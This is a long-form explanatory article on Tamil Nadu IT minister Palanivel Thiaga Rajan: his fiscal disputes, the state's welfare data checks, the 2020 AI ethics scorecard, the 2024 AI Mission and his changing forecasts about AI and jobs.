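# Palanivel Thiaga Rajan on AI governance and Tamil Nadu's AI strategy

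## His career before 2023 and the powers of an Indian state

Palanivel Thiaga Rajan (born 1966), often called PTR, is an Indian politician who was minister for information technology and digital services in the southern state of Tamil Nadu from 11 May 2023 to 5 May 2026. He was in charge of the state's policy on artificial intelligence, including the Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission, a two-year programme which the state approved in October 2024. He belongs to the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), a Tamil regional party that governed the state from 2021 to 2026 under Chief Minister M. K. Stalin. Earlier, as the state's finance minister for two years, he set out views on government data and on the powers of India's national government (the Union) that are relevant to his later work on AI.

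Thiaga Rajan comes from a political family but trained as an engineer. He took a first degree in chemical engineering at Tiruchirappalli, in Tamil Nadu, and a doctorate at the University at Buffalo in human factors engineering, the study of how people and technical systems work together. He then took an MBA in finance at the MIT Sloan School of Management. He worked as an operations consultant from 1990 and joined the investment bank Lehman Brothers as a trader in 2001. He was its head of offshore capital markets when he left in 2008, the year the bank collapsed. He rose to managing director at Standard Chartered in Singapore and left banking in 2014. He won the state assembly seat of Madurai Central in 2016, kept it in 2021 and lost it in 2026.

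He became finance minister on 7 May 2021, during India's second wave of Covid-19. In his last budget speech, *Budget Estimates for the year 2023-24*, Thiaga Rajan (2023) put the state's annual revenue deficit, the gap between its current income and its current spending, at around Rs 30,000 crore (a crore is 10 million), down from the roughly Rs 62,000 crore his government had inherited. The inherited figure came from a pandemic year, so the improvement was smaller when measured against 2019-20, the last year before Covid, at about Rs 5,000 crore.

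### What a state can decide about AI

India's constitution divides lawmaking power by subject. The Seventh Schedule has a Union List, on which only the national Parliament may legislate, a State List for the state assemblies, and a Concurrent List on which both may legislate, with Parliament's law generally prevailing if the two conflict. AI is on none of these lists. Article 248 gives Parliament power over any subject missing from the State and Concurrent Lists, so a general AI law, such as one that licensed models or made their developers liable for harm, would most likely fall to Parliament. The Union List also covers telephones, broadcasting and similar forms of communication. A state has more power to legislate where AI touches a subject on the State List. Indian courts classify a law by what it is substantially about, so a state law on how its police use facial recognition could probably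 count as a law on policing.

Parliament has already passed the two most relevant statutes. One of them, the Information Technology Act 2000, gives legal force to electronic records and signatures, defines computer crimes, and sets the conditions under which online platforms are not liable for what their users post. State governments may make rules under it only on narrow matters, mainly how their own offices accept and issue electronic documents.

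The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 gives the Union government partial control over even a state's own welfare records. The Act applies to governments as well as companies, and the Union appoints the board that enforces it. A state may use personal data to provide subsidies and other benefits without asking for fresh consent. But if the data comes from a database the state already holds, the Union must first have listed that database in an official notification, and the state must handle the data according to standards in Union policy or in law.

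A state still has considerable powers. Police, public health, agriculture and land are on the State List, and education has been on the Concurrent List since 1976. Article 298 allows a state to make contracts for any purpose, so it can buy AI systems and attach conditions to the purchase even without the power to regulate the AI industry. It can also decide what its police use, what its schools teach and, within Union law, how its departments collect and share data.

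In *Budget Estimates for the year 2022-2023*, Thiaga Rajan (2022) let departments and state-owned companies buy innovative products worth up to Rs 50 lakh directly from Tamil Nadu start-ups. He also announced changes to the state's tender rules that would make electronic procurement compulsory from April 2023. He allotted Rs 10,285 crore to the police, part of it for a new centre to counter crimes arising from fake news on social media, and Rs 199.60 crore to the information technology department, about a fiftieth as much. School education received Rs 40,299 crore in the following year's budget. An IT minister who wanted to change how Tamil Nadu used AI would therefore have to work largely through departments that answered to other ministers.

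### The dispute over votes in the GST Council

Spending power depends on revenue, and the Union controls most of the large taxes, including the tax on incomes. Thiaga Rajan's first quarrel as finance minister was over this control, at a meeting of the GST Council, which sets the goods and services tax that replaced most national and state taxes on sales in 2017. The Union finance minister chairs the council and each state sends a minister. The GST Council's *GST and Co-operative Federalism* describes it as a body in which 31 states and union territories pool their indirect tax powers with the Union. Formally, the council only makes recommendations, and governments set the rates on the basis of them, as the junior finance minister Chaudhary (2025) told Parliament in *GST Classification and Taxation*. Under Article 279A of the constitution, the Union holds a third of the voting weight and the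 states share the other two thirds equally, so Tamil Nadu, with more than 70 million people, has the same weight as Goa, with about 1.5 million. A decision needs three quarters of the weighted votes.

In remarks prepared for the meeting of 28 May 2021, three weeks after he took office, Thiaga Rajan (2021) called this arrangement an injustice to larger and more developed states. He proposed that votes instead follow each state's seats in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, where Tamil Nadu has 18 members and Goa has one. He also argued that India already gave its states less power to tax than countries as different as China and the United States gave theirs, and that GST had reduced that power further. The council met once a quarter at best, and he thought it was becoming a "rubber-stamp authority" while officials in the Union's tax administration made the policy. He based these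 complaints on the view that "there is no Union without the States", since every Union minister owes a seat to voters in some state and every senior civil servant comes on deputation from one.

His figures on money are the strongest part of the case. The Union must share its ordinary taxes with the states, but it keeps the proceeds of cesses, which are taxes levied for a stated purpose. According to Thiaga Rajan, cesses grew from Rs 1.4 lakh crore in the financial year 2014 to Rs 2.55 lakh crore in 2020, which largely cancelled an increase in the states' share of the ordinary taxes. Petrol was his plainest example. In his first budget speech, *Revised Budget for the year 2021-2022*, Thiaga Rajan (2021) said that Union levies on petrol had risen from Rs 10.39 a litre in May 2014 to Rs 32.90, while the part the Union had to share with the states shrank.

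His argument about how the shared taxes are divided among the states was more debatable. Thiaga Rajan told the assembly in 2022 that Tamil Nadu had 6.12 per cent of India's population and close to 10 per cent of its economy but received only 4.079 per cent of the pool. He wanted the formula to reflect where the taxes originate. But one purpose of the pool is to move money from richer states to poorer ones, and it can move less the more closely each state's share matches its contribution.

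Mauvin Godinho, Goa's transport minister and its representative on the council, objected to his remarks on voting. "We all have equal rights," Godinho told a press conference the next day, according to the Deccan Herald, comparing the states to citizens, who each have one vote whatever their standing. He demanded an apology for what he saw as an insult to small states. Godinho said that the Union finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had told Thiaga Rajan in the meeting that there was "no bigger vote or smaller vote". Godinho also accused Thiaga Rajan of having said "shut up". Thiaga Rajan denied the allegations and refused to apologise, according to The Hindu, and said that he had defended Goa's rights. Godinho replied that the council had put him, a minister from a small state, on four of its ministerial working groups, according to Herald Goa's *War of words between Goa-TN ministers continues*.

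Godinho appealed to equality between states, and Thiaga Rajan to equality between the people who live in them. *Voting value in GST council should be based on state's population* (Sivapriyan, 2021) quotes him telling reporters on 29 May that "Democracy is proportional representation." He was less clear about what the votes should be proportional to, and named population, manufacturing capability, consumption and income per head as possible measures. Weighting votes by population would favour Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, which are large and poor, while weighting them by income per head would favour Goa, one of the richest states in the country. Any change would require a constitutional amendment ratified by at least half of the state assemblies, many of which would be voting to reduce their own state's weight.

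He pressed the point in a newspaper column that June. In *Why the distortions built into GST are coming undone*, Thiaga Rajan and Chakravarty (2021) argued that medical products for Covid would already have been tax-free under proportional voting. That would be true only if the Union had agreed, because its third of the votes is enough to block any decision, however the states divide the rest.

The council can also be viewed more favourably than he viewed it. Drabu (2023), in *The Goods and Services Tax Council*, describes an exchange in which the states pooled their powers of taxation while the Union shared its own with them. In May 2022 the Supreme Court held, in *Union of India v. Mohit Minerals*, that the council's recommendations do not bind Parliament or the state assemblies, though a state that set its own rates would break up the common tax. Three months after that judgment, Thiaga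 Rajan still called the council a rubber stamp and an instance of the Union's "colonising power" in an interview published by South First as *Union government uses the GST Council as a rubber stamp* (2022).

### Clean and linked data

Thiaga Rajan argued that the state government should run on accurate records that departments can compare. His first budget speech, on 13 August 2021, had a section on "Data Centric Governance". In it, he called the lack of good data on beneficiaries the "fundamental limitation" on the state's ability to run its welfare schemes, and he proposed linking all available government data to establish the true economic position of every household. As an example of information the state had held without acting on it, he cited one of its own databases, which had recorded in 2017 that people were illegally occupying more than 2.05 lakh hectares of government land.

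The case he documented best concerned the government's own bank accounts. For years, departments, local bodies and state-run societies had drawn money from the treasury and left it in banks, where the finance department could not see it. He set up a task force to gather details of all such accounts as of 31 March 2021. It asked both the banks and the departments that held the money, to check their answers against each other, and sorted the balances by whether their schemes had closed or were still running. In a statement issued over his name on 1 November (Government of Tamil Nadu, 2021), he reported that Rs 1,946.31 crore could go back to the treasury at once. In future, agencies would receive new money for a scheme only after they had spent the last instalment. The recovery was a modest one-time gain, equal to about 3 per cent of the revenue deficit he had inherited.

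The same statement described a second use of data. The Tamil Nadu e-Governance Agency (TNeGA), the state body that builds and oversees digital government systems, was analysing the lists of people who drew old-age pensions and subsidised rice. The plan was to connect such lists to the register of births and deaths, so that a birth would add a person to the family's ration card and a death would remove one. The review had already turned up dead people who were still drawing pensions and rice, borrowers with several loans on the same small plot, and loans against jewellery that nobody had pledged. Thiaga Rajan gave no totals for these cases. According to a news report that WebJosh reposted, officials cancelled around 2 lakh ration cards in 2021, most because the holders had died and the rest because they had left the state. The previous high was 1.63 lakh, in 2018.

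By his 2022 budget the work was called the Tamil Nadu Data Purity Project, and he was also using databases to identify the women who would qualify for a promised basic income. By March 2023 TNeGA had found ineligible people in schemes for loan waivers, pensions, health insurance, farm support and food, according to Sathyanarayana, in *TN to enhance data purity checks, weed out ineligible beneficiaries*. The state's Special Programme Implementation Department was to bring the departments together to remove these people from the schemes, and an unnamed official there expected "substantial savings".

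Checks of this kind can also remove people who are entitled to help. Shanmughasundaram (2023) reported in February 2023 that the authorities had removed nearly four lakh workers from the state's welfare boards for informal labour, after an analysis by TNeGA and a scrutiny of 9.87 lakh registrations. The officials cited 11 reasons. Some, such as death or a government job, are good grounds for removal. Others were a wrongly entered number from Aadhaar, the national identity system, or a ration card not linked to it, and these faults don't show whether the worker qualifies. Shanmughasundaram does not report how many of the four lakh fell into each group, which would show whether the exercise was fair.

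In The Hindu's November 2021 article *Tamil Nadu's data centric governance project needs to ensure data, privacy protection*, experts called the project well intended but warned that the state had yet to deal with privacy and cyber-attacks. India had no general data protection statute until Parliament passed one in August 2023, three months after Thiaga Rajan left the finance ministry.

### The move to the IT department

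His departure followed a controversy over two audio clips. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, the state head of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs at the Union level, released the clips and said the voice in them was Thiaga Rajan's. In one, the speaker accused members of the DMK of illegally amassing $3.6 billion; in the other, he disparaged the party and praised the BJP. Thiaga Rajan denied that the recordings were genuine and called the first "machine-generated".

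Journalists then had three teams of forensic specialists examine the clips, and Rest of World published the results in *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023). One team judged the first, noisy clip very likely fake, while the other two reached no firm conclusion. All three considered the second clip authentic. That weighs against his denial of the second recording but does not settle the matter, since detection tools give probabilities. Rest of World suggested that the affair might be India's first prominent case of the "liar's dividend", the advantage public figures gain from being able to dismiss real recordings as deepfakes.

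Stalin moved him to information technology in a cabinet reshuffle on 11 May 2023, which some of the Indian press treated as a demotion. His new department included TNeGA, which had carried out the data checks he championed as finance minister. The Electronics Corporation of Tamil Nadu (ELCOT) buys computer equipment for government offices and develops the state's technology parks. The iTNT Hub, for which he had budgeted Rs 54.61 crore in 2022, supports start-ups that work on AI and other new technologies. The ICT Academy trains college teachers and students in the skills that technology employers look for.

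## The 2020 ethics policy and the AI Mission of 2024

When Thiaga Rajan moved to the IT department in May 2023, Tamil Nadu already had a policy on the AI systems its own offices used. The previous state government, led by the DMK's main rival, the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam, had approved it on 18 September 2020 in Government Order 24, a formal written decision of a state department. Chief Minister Edappadi K. Palaniswami launched it together with policies on blockchain and cybersecurity. IndiaAI, the Union government's AI portal, described Tamil Nadu as the first Indian state with its own policies on the three subjects.

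TNeGA drafted the state government's *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020*. The policy's two main tools are a list of six problems called TAM-DEF and a scorecard called DEEP-MAX. Both come from a 2019 article in the *International Journal of Information Management*, which Santosh Misra, then TNeGA's chief executive, co-wrote with many others.

The policy applies to state departments, to public bodies that the state owns, controls or aids, and to the state's joint ventures. It therefore covers the police but not an ordinary private bank, though a private firm that sells AI to a department would be subject to the policy's conditions as a supplier. The policy sets no penalty for departments that ignore it and gives residents no way to complain about a system. Its wording is also mandatory in some places and advisory in others. Agencies "would have to follow" the guidelines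 on buying AI, but they are only requested to consult TNeGA in one guideline and encouraged to keep their scores up to date in another.

### TAM-DEF and DEEP-MAX

TAM-DEF takes its name from the initials of the six problems:

- Transparency: officials must be able to explain a system's decisions and produce a record of them in a dispute.
- Accountability: liability laws assume that a person controls the machine, which is harder to maintain once the machine decides for itself.
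- Misuse: people may turn a system to purposes its makers never intended.
- Digital divide: communities with poor data or little internet access stand to gain least from AI.
- Ethics: a system should protect privacy and respect values such as dignity and compassion.
- Fairness: a system must be free of gender and racial bias and must stay away from "social profiling", especially in law enforcement, fraud detection and crime prevention.

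TNeGA did not define social profiling. It named race, gender, religion, language and food habits as kinds of diversity to check, but left out caste, a serious gap in a policy for an Indian state.

DEEP-MAX turns these concerns into seven criteria. A system gets 1 for each criterion it meets and 0 for each it fails, and the buyer may drop any criterion irrelevant to the use. TNeGA's example was a tool that identifies crop pests, for which the diversity criterion is "probably not relevant". The table below scores such a tool alongside a police system that compares faces on street cameras with a watch list. Both systems and their scores are invented for illustration.

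| Criterion | Question | Crop-pest detector | Police face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Did the training cover differences such as gender, religion and colour? | Dropped | 0: the supplier cannot show whose faces it used |
| Equity and fairness | Does it treat everyone fairly? | 1: every farmer gets the same quality of advice | 0: it wrongly matches women more often than men |
| Ethics | Does it preserve dignity, respect and compassion? | 1: the farmer decides what to do | 1: an officer must confirm a match before stopping anyone |
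| Privacy and data protection | Does it have protection built in? | 1: it stores no names or locations | 0: it keeps the faces of all passers-by |
| Misuse protection | Does its design discourage misuse? | 1: it accepts only photographs of crops | 0: staff can add a face to the watch list without leaving a trace |
| Audit and transparency | Can others check its decisions? | 1: it saves each photograph and result | 1: it logs every search |
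| Cross-geography and society | Does it work across regions and for disadvantaged groups? | 0: it fails on hill crops | 1: it works equally well in cities and villages |

The pest detector scores five out of six and the police system three out of seven. The policy calls for a "satisfactory" score but leaves the government to set the pass mark later, so it is unclear what a department should do with these totals. The policy also gives all seven criteria the same weight, so a police system that failed only on fairness would score six out of seven, slightly better than the pest detector, although its mistakes could put innocent people in custody.

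A single 1 or 0 also doesn't show how often a system goes wrong. Suppose the police cameras scan 100,000 people a day, ten of whom are on the watch list, and wrongly match one person in a thousand. Even if the cameras catch all ten, about 100 of the day's 110 alerts will be for the wrong person. A system with a tenth of that error rate would produce about ten false alerts, yet both could score 1. TNeGA planned to replace the binary scores with a scale from 0 to 10, based on standard test data that it would develop with research institutions. The new scale would still not have measured overall accuracy or legal accountability, because none of the criteria covers them, even though legal accountability is one of the six problems in TAM-DEF.

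Departments were to score a system again within six months, because AI systems "tend to be self-learning". Many systems stay fixed until their supplier updates them, but repeat tests would still be useful because cameras, crops and populations change. TNeGA would put the scores on a public blockchain called ACTS (AI Certification, Transparency and Scorecard), a shared record in which later changes to an entry are easy to detect. The blockchain would also certify the training data. For a police face-recognition system, it would record every change to the database of criminals' faces and who authorised it.

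Under this plan TNeGA had nearly every role. It built AI tools for departments, advised them on what to buy, helped them work out the scores and kept the record. The main check on it was to be a monitoring committee under the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant. The committee would include officials from several departments, including law, and experts from universities and research institutes.

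Free Software Foundation Tamil Nadu (FSFTN), a group that campaigns for software whose code anyone may inspect and change, responded within days with *Comments on AI Policy 2020* (2020). The group welcomed the policy but demanded that the state publish the code of any AI used in government services under an open source licence, so that outsiders could look for faults. Open code would help, but bias in a trained model usually comes from its data and learned parameters, so outsiders would need access to those as well.

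The group's questions about the scorecard were harder to answer. It asked who would check the test data, what threshold a system had to reach, and whether people or algorithms would do the scoring. It also objected that the policy had no provision on mass surveillance and left open whether the police could use AI to hunt down protesters. The planned log of changes to the face database would not have prevented such use, though it might have exposed it afterwards. FSFTN's worry about blockchains' electricity use was weaker, because the high consumption comes from the competitive computation behind currencies such as Bitcoin, which a government-run blockchain does not need.

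### Whether the state used the scorecard

The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Policy Note 2023-2024* (2023), which accompanied the IT department's annual budget request, described three systems that the scorecard should have covered. The department reported that an app had detected cataracts in 20,000 patients and that farmers were already using a pest detector on their phones. It was also testing a face-recognition attendance system on 1,000 public health workers and planned to extend it to 35,000. The department mentioned an industry award for the pest detector, the kind of tool TNeGA had used as its example, but gave no DEEP-MAX score for any of the three systems. The note's chapter on policies and standards covered data and cybersecurity but not the AI policy.

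Little had changed two years later, under Thiaga Rajan. TNeGA had said it would offer the ACTS blockchain to departments once the state's general blockchain platform was running. By the time the Government of Tamil Nadu published its *Policy Note 2025-2026* (2025), that platform was live and held more than 350,000 certificates and more than 3.6 million registered documents. The department wrote in passing that TNeGA implements the state's AI policies, but the note's chapters on AI and blockchain contain no scores and no mention of ACTS or the monitoring committee.

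No score, ACTS entry or record of a committee meeting has turned up elsewhere either. Officials may have scored some systems privately, but the scores were supposed to be public, so that part of the policy had still failed. Nearly three years of this neglect came before Thiaga Rajan's appointment, but there is no sign that he ended it or spoke publicly about the 2020 policy.

### Who announced the AI Mission

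The state approved the Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission on 9 October 2024, in Government Order 25. The order and its annex, the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Formulation of Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission Document* (2024), trace the idea to an announcement by "the Honourable Minister for Information Technology and Digital Services" in the 2023-24 budget session. Thiaga Rajan held that post when the order came out, so a reader could easily assume that he made the announcement.

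It was almost certainly his predecessor, T. Mano Thangaraj. The Government of Tamil Nadu's policy note for that session has Thangaraj's name on the cover, and Thiaga Rajan was still finance minister that spring. Thiaga Rajan's name is on the following year's edition, *Policy Note 2024-2025* (2024).

Thangam Thennarasu, who had succeeded Thiaga Rajan as finance minister, made a second announcement in his budget speech of 19 February 2024. He said the mission would develop guidelines for using AI in education, employment, industry, research and medicine, according to the Free Press Journal's *Tamil Nadu to Leverage AI in Education Through AI Mission*. It would also set clear protocols with help from professors and industry executives. TNeGA submitted its proposal a week later and waited more than seven months for approval. Thiaga Rajan was in charge of the department while it turned two other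 ministers' announcements into a funded plan.

### What the mission was to do

TNeGA wanted Tamil Nadu to become one of the leading AI hubs within five years. The mission had eight objectives. It would promote research, train people, form partnerships, find problems in government that AI could solve, and build trial solutions. It would also provide computing power to researchers and start-ups, share government data within the law, and set guidelines for ethical use.

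TNeGA had already picked 12 use cases. Four dealt with language: a chatbot that follows fixed rules, a more conversational one for farmers, a voice version, and a tool that matches names by sound to help find the same person under different spellings in different records. Three would analyse images to identify crop pests, count vehicles and detect changes in land use. Others would forecast demand for electricity and groundwater, study crime records, and examine transactions in the subsidised food system. The last would use the State Family Database, which links residents' records across departments, to predict who was likely to benefit from a scheme. It came closest to the data work Thiaga Rajan had championed as finance minister.

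The total budget was Rs 13.93 crore over two years, about $1.7 million at the time.

| Component | Rs crore | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 3.20 | Two GPU servers, storage, analysis software and a laboratory |
| Staff | 1.93 | A three-person management unit and higher pay for TNeGA's AI developers |
| Software | 8.00 | Four projects by start-ups, companies or research institutions |
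| Promotion | 0.80 | A conference, two workshops, a hackathon and training |

The state government was to provide about Rs 9.93 crore of this, with the rest coming from money that the iTNT Hub, ELCOT and the ICT Academy already had. The servers' specification included the Nvidia H100, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. Two such servers could run modest applications or adapt existing models, but were far too few to train a large language model from scratch.

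The management unit consisted of a product manager and two analysts, who would collect data from departments and coordinate the work. TNeGA's own team of eight developers would build the trial versions and the simpler tools. But TNeGA rated nine of the 12 use cases as complex, and it had money for only four outside projects, two of them simple. The plan allowed for more applications if they fitted the budget or other departments paid for them.

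Progress was slow at first. The Government of Tamil Nadu's policy note for 2025-26, which has figures up to March 2025, repeats the mission's objectives and describes most of its work in the future tense. TNeGA "will interact" with departments to find use cases, although it had listed 12 the year before. The note does not name any application completed under the mission.

### How the mission differed from the 2020 policy

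The 2020 policy and the 2024 mission both offered start-ups government data and computing power, and called for AI training for officials. But the policy set conditions that a system should meet before the public encountered it, while the mission was mainly a plan to build more systems.

The difference is clearest in policing. In 2020 TNeGA wrote that AI should avoid social profiling in law enforcement and crime prevention. In the mission document it proposed "predictive policing", which would use past crime data to send officers to areas of higher risk, and listed the analysis of criminal records as one of 12 use cases. Forecasts of where crime will happen can work without information about individuals, so they are not automatically social profiling. But crime data partly reflect where the police have patrolled before. If officers have long concentrated on a poor neighbourhood, they will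 have recorded more offences there, and a system trained on those records will send them back. Where people of one caste or religion live close together, forecasts about the neighbourhood can in effect profile the group. Assessing the system against DEEP-MAX's diversity, equity and misuse criteria could have revealed such problems before the police used it.

In 2024 TNeGA undertook to write guidelines on bias, transparency, accountability and privacy, and it wanted AI predictions to come with explanations. But the budget has no line for evaluating systems, and TNeGA's developers were to review the applications that outside firms built. The chief minister would review the mission periodically, and TNeGA's governing council would approve individual projects. The plan does not include a committee like the one planned in 2020, with a specific duty to monitor safety and ethics. The names TAM-DEF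 and DEEP-MAX do not appear in the digitised copy, which lacks some introductory pages.

*Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, a National e-Governance Division blog post on a Union government website, credits Government Order 25 of 2024 with scoring in the style of TAM-DEF and DEEP-MAX, procurement guidance and a monitoring committee. These all belong to Government Order 24 of 2020, and the adjacent numbers may explain the mix-up. The post carries a disclaimer that the views are its authors' own. The error makes the mission appear to have safeguards that its plan did not include.

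The 2024 order did not withdraw the 2020 policy. Officially, a department was still supposed to give any of the mission's tools a DEEP-MAX score before adopting it.

### The policies he promised in July 2024

Three months before the mission was approved, Thiaga Rajan promised new policies on AI and on deep tech, meaning technology based on advanced scientific or engineering research. He was speaking at the first anniversary of the iTNT Hub, and The Hindu's *State to unveil AI, Deep Tech policy, look at Deep Tech Fund* reported that the policies would come "soon". The deep-tech policy would follow one that the Union government was preparing, support product design, and bring designers, developers and manufacturers together. He also said the state was considering a fund for deep-tech companies. The article does not mention that Tamil Nadu already had an AI policy.

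The state had apparently issued neither policy by the following spring. The Government of Tamil Nadu's note for 2025-26 listed its policies on information technology, data centres, data and blockchain, and a draft on animation and gaming that was awaiting approval, but no new policy on AI or deep tech. The mission document could not replace the AI policy he had promised, because it left the rules on ethical use to be written later.

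## His speeches on jobs and the Tamil language, 2023 to 2026

Four months after promising new policies on AI and deep tech, Thiaga Rajan spoke about AI's effect on jobs in his closing speech at The Hindu AI Summit, which the newspaper held in Chennai on 21 November 2024. The Hindu's *AI is augmentative technology rather than a replacement* (2024) quotes him calling AI an "augmentative technology", meaning that it would make workers more productive without replacing them. By September 2025 he was telling students that machines could already do much of the IT industry's work.

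### The argument of November 2024

He began with the growth of data. The first computer in his house in Madurai, in 1981, had a 20-megabyte hard drive, and an ordinary phone now holds hundreds of gigabytes. People once typed data into computers by hand, but machines now collect and store it automatically, and algorithms can turn it into results without anyone having handled it. He said this encourages the notion that "we don't need a human being in between".

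Thiaga Rajan thought more automation was inevitable but did not think it was "growing exponentially fast". AI still had many flaws, and people would need time to clean the data before they could use AI well. Until then it would mostly assist workers. In an interview at the summit, published by The Federal as *Tamil Nadu's IT sector no longer back office of the world*, he said that significant job losses might come later, and gradually. India would meanwhile have the world's largest working-age population for 20 years, which he saw as a chance to benefit from AI.

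He gave an example from his own government. When Tamil Nadu introduced Pudhumai Penn, a scholarship for young women from government schools who go on to higher education, officials had to combine datasets they had never used together. When the state extended the scheme to young men, the work was "almost straightforward". The example supports his point that poor data slows automation, but it also suggests that the delay may be short, since officials had to do the hardest part only once.

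The weakest step in the argument is the inference that jobs are secure because AI assists workers. If a tool lets a programmer do 25 per cent more work in a day, a firm can complete the same contracts with 20 per cent fewer programmers. Employment holds up only if clients order about 25 per cent more work. Cheaper software can bring in that work by attracting new customers, but the tool's need for a human operator does not guarantee it.

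India's large workforce doesn't guarantee time to adapt either, because a young population becomes a problem when employers want fewer workers. Tamil Nadu is also ageing faster than the country as a whole. In March 2026 the State Planning Commission, an advisory body of the government he served in, warned that the state had only five to seven years to prepare its workforce for AI, according to HRKatha's *Tamil Nadu has 5–7 years to prepare workforce for AI shift* (2026). The commission estimated the fertility rate at 1.3 children per woman, far below the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and the share of residents over 60 at about 14 per cent.

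### Retraining

Thiaga Rajan's answer to later job losses was education. He told The Federal that Naan Mudhalvan, the state's main skills scheme, was training students and recent graduates with companies such as Oracle. He also thought schools might have to spend less time on memorisation and more on logic, reasoning and scientific awareness.

He was confident partly because the state's IT firms had moved on from "being merely the back office of the world" to more advanced work. Much of that work is programming, which AI systems have learned quickly, so the move away from routine tasks may give less protection from automation than expected. According to figures in the interview, 80 to 85 per cent of the state's IT workers were Tamil, so most job losses in the industry would fall on Tamil Nadu's own people. Thiaga Rajan attributed the high share to the market and to the state's large output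 of graduates.

Stalin had launched Naan Mudhalvan in March 2022 to train a million young people a year. The Tamil Nadu Skill Development Corporation, which was outside Thiaga Rajan's department, ran it. Its managing director, Innocent Divya, told the same summit that students saw their future in AI and that teachers were taking it up too (The Hindu, 2024).

The State Planning Commission was less satisfied. Tamil Nadu's universities, 463 engineering colleges, 492 polytechnics and 503 industrial training institutes produced more than 500,000 graduates a year, but most academic programmes had no dedicated AI curriculum and no effective system for measuring what training achieved. Without such a system, even very high enrolment is weak evidence that a course has made anyone more employable.

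The commission also found too little structured retraining for mid-career workers. This is a serious gap in Thiaga Rajan's plan, because automation would first affect people who already have jobs, while the programmes he described were for students and recent graduates. The commission proposed compulsory AI literacy courses for undergraduates, a unit to gather information on AI and the workforce, and AI training for car workers between Chennai and Hosur, an industrial town near Bengaluru.

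The Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026) reported a study that found that only 16 per cent of Indian IT staff had AI skills and that the country was 53 per cent short of the generative AI specialists it needed. These figures show a demand for training, but they do not show that retraining would find work for everyone, because a shortage of specialists can exist alongside a surplus of ordinary programmers.

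### How the forecast held up

Thiaga Rajan was more optimistic when he opened a centre for automotive AI in Coimbatore, the state's second-largest city, apparently in December 2024. The centre is run by iMerit, a company that prepares training data. DT Next's *AI will boost, not take away jobs, says TN minister PTR* reports his argument that jobs in the field would keep increasing because machine learning was at its "kindergarten stage" and people had a crucial role in feeding it relevant data. Labelling images for driving systems employs people, but it is a small part of the labour market, and the systems they help train may replace workers elsewhere.

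For about a year, his view that AI would not soon replace many workers looked sound. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times as high. Students who started a four-year engineering degree in the year of his speech were then only about halfway through it.

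The index measures what AI can do, and employers may take years to reorganise their work around AI. The projects in the index also differ from the usual work of Indian IT firms, which maintain and connect large computer systems for clients. But Thiaga Rajan had based his forecast partly on the technology's flaws, and on this evidence they were shrinking much faster than he expected.

The employment figures are harder to interpret. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT firm, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 people, or 2 per cent of its staff. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed a skills mismatch and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. The company's workforce fell from about 613,000 to 593,000 between the end of June and the end of September, but that drop also includes people who left by choice.

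A year later TCS was forming a group of 8,900 AI engineers and rejecting the idea that AI would disrupt employment, according to the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026). In Tamil Nadu, a smaller firm agreed with the state government to recruit more than 1,000 AI and data staff within 12 months, as Deccan Chronicle's *GWC Data.AI To Create 1,000 AI Jobs In Tamil Nadu* (2026) reported. The TCS engineers may have moved from other teams, and the smaller firm may not hire as many people as it agreed to, so neither company's plans show whether AI was creating more jobs than it removed.

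Thiaga Rajan had already changed his emphasis by then. At a graduation ceremony at VIT Chennai, a private university, on 5 September 2025, he said that machines could "already write their own code and automate much of IT work". The New Indian Express' *AI will democratise careers, says PTR* (2025) quotes him predicting that people would no longer need to master a complex programming language, because the machine would do that part, and that the difficulty would be in telling it what to do.

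He had substantially changed his view of the IT industry, though he did not present it as a change. In 2024 he had told employers that AI would assist their staff for some time. Now he was telling students that an engineering degree might no longer lead to a career in software. He remained hopeful about employment in general and said that the world would need experts in the sciences, humanities, law and ethics, which machines "cannot replace". That distinction is doubtful. Much of a lawyer's or a scientist's work also consists of reading, reasoning and writing, so if AI can take over programming, it may well take over parts of those jobs too.

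### The Umagine TN conferences

Umagine TN, the state government's annual technology conference in Chennai, began in March 2023. He gave a keynote speech there on 24 March as finance minister, before he became IT minister, on access to technology, support for start-ups and worker training. The News Minute's *Umagine Chennai day 2* (2023) mentions no comments by him on AI, and none were found from the second conference, in 2024.

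The third edition opened on 9 January 2025. The software company Entrans, in *UmagineTN 2025 highlights*, wrote that Thiaga Rajan described AI and machine learning as a way to create jobs and spoke about expanding the centres where residents can use government services online. According to DT Next's *TN to establish 2 million sq ft AI-focused IT park in Coimbatore* (2025), Chief Minister Stalin said that Thiaga Rajan had repeatedly emphasised that AI would not entail job losses, and added that it "would only increase employment opportunities". This was a stronger claim than the minister had made in November, when he said that losses might come later.

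Stalin's main announcement was the Coimbatore park, which the state would build with private partners. He wanted growth to spread beyond Chennai, and the park would add to the state's existing technology parks in smaller cities. The plan for a building of two million square feet depended on the same optimistic forecast that AI firms would employ many people.

Thiaga Rajan announced the fourth edition of Umagine, the state's annual technology conference, held on 8 and 9 January 2026, in a video on X. He said that "resilience in human capital" and exposure to new ideas would drive growth at a time of new trade barriers, according to The Hindu's *TN to host 4th annual technology conference, Umagine, on January 8-9* (2025). At the conference the state released its Deep Tech Startup Policy 2025-26, a year and a half after he had promised one. Stalin also said that the government had given college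 students laptops with a subscription to an AI service, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Tamil Nadu Should Be on Top in Next Gen’s Technology* (2026). The laptops gave students practice with AI tools but could not make up for the missing courses that the planning commission described two months later.

### Tamil and AI

Thiaga Rajan had spoken more anxiously about AI at Kani Tamil 24, an international conference on Tamil computing held in Chennai from 8 to 10 February 2024. The state had announced the conference in its 2023-24 budget, which he presented as finance minister. The Tamil Virtual Academy, a state body that grew out of a similar conference in 1999, organised it.

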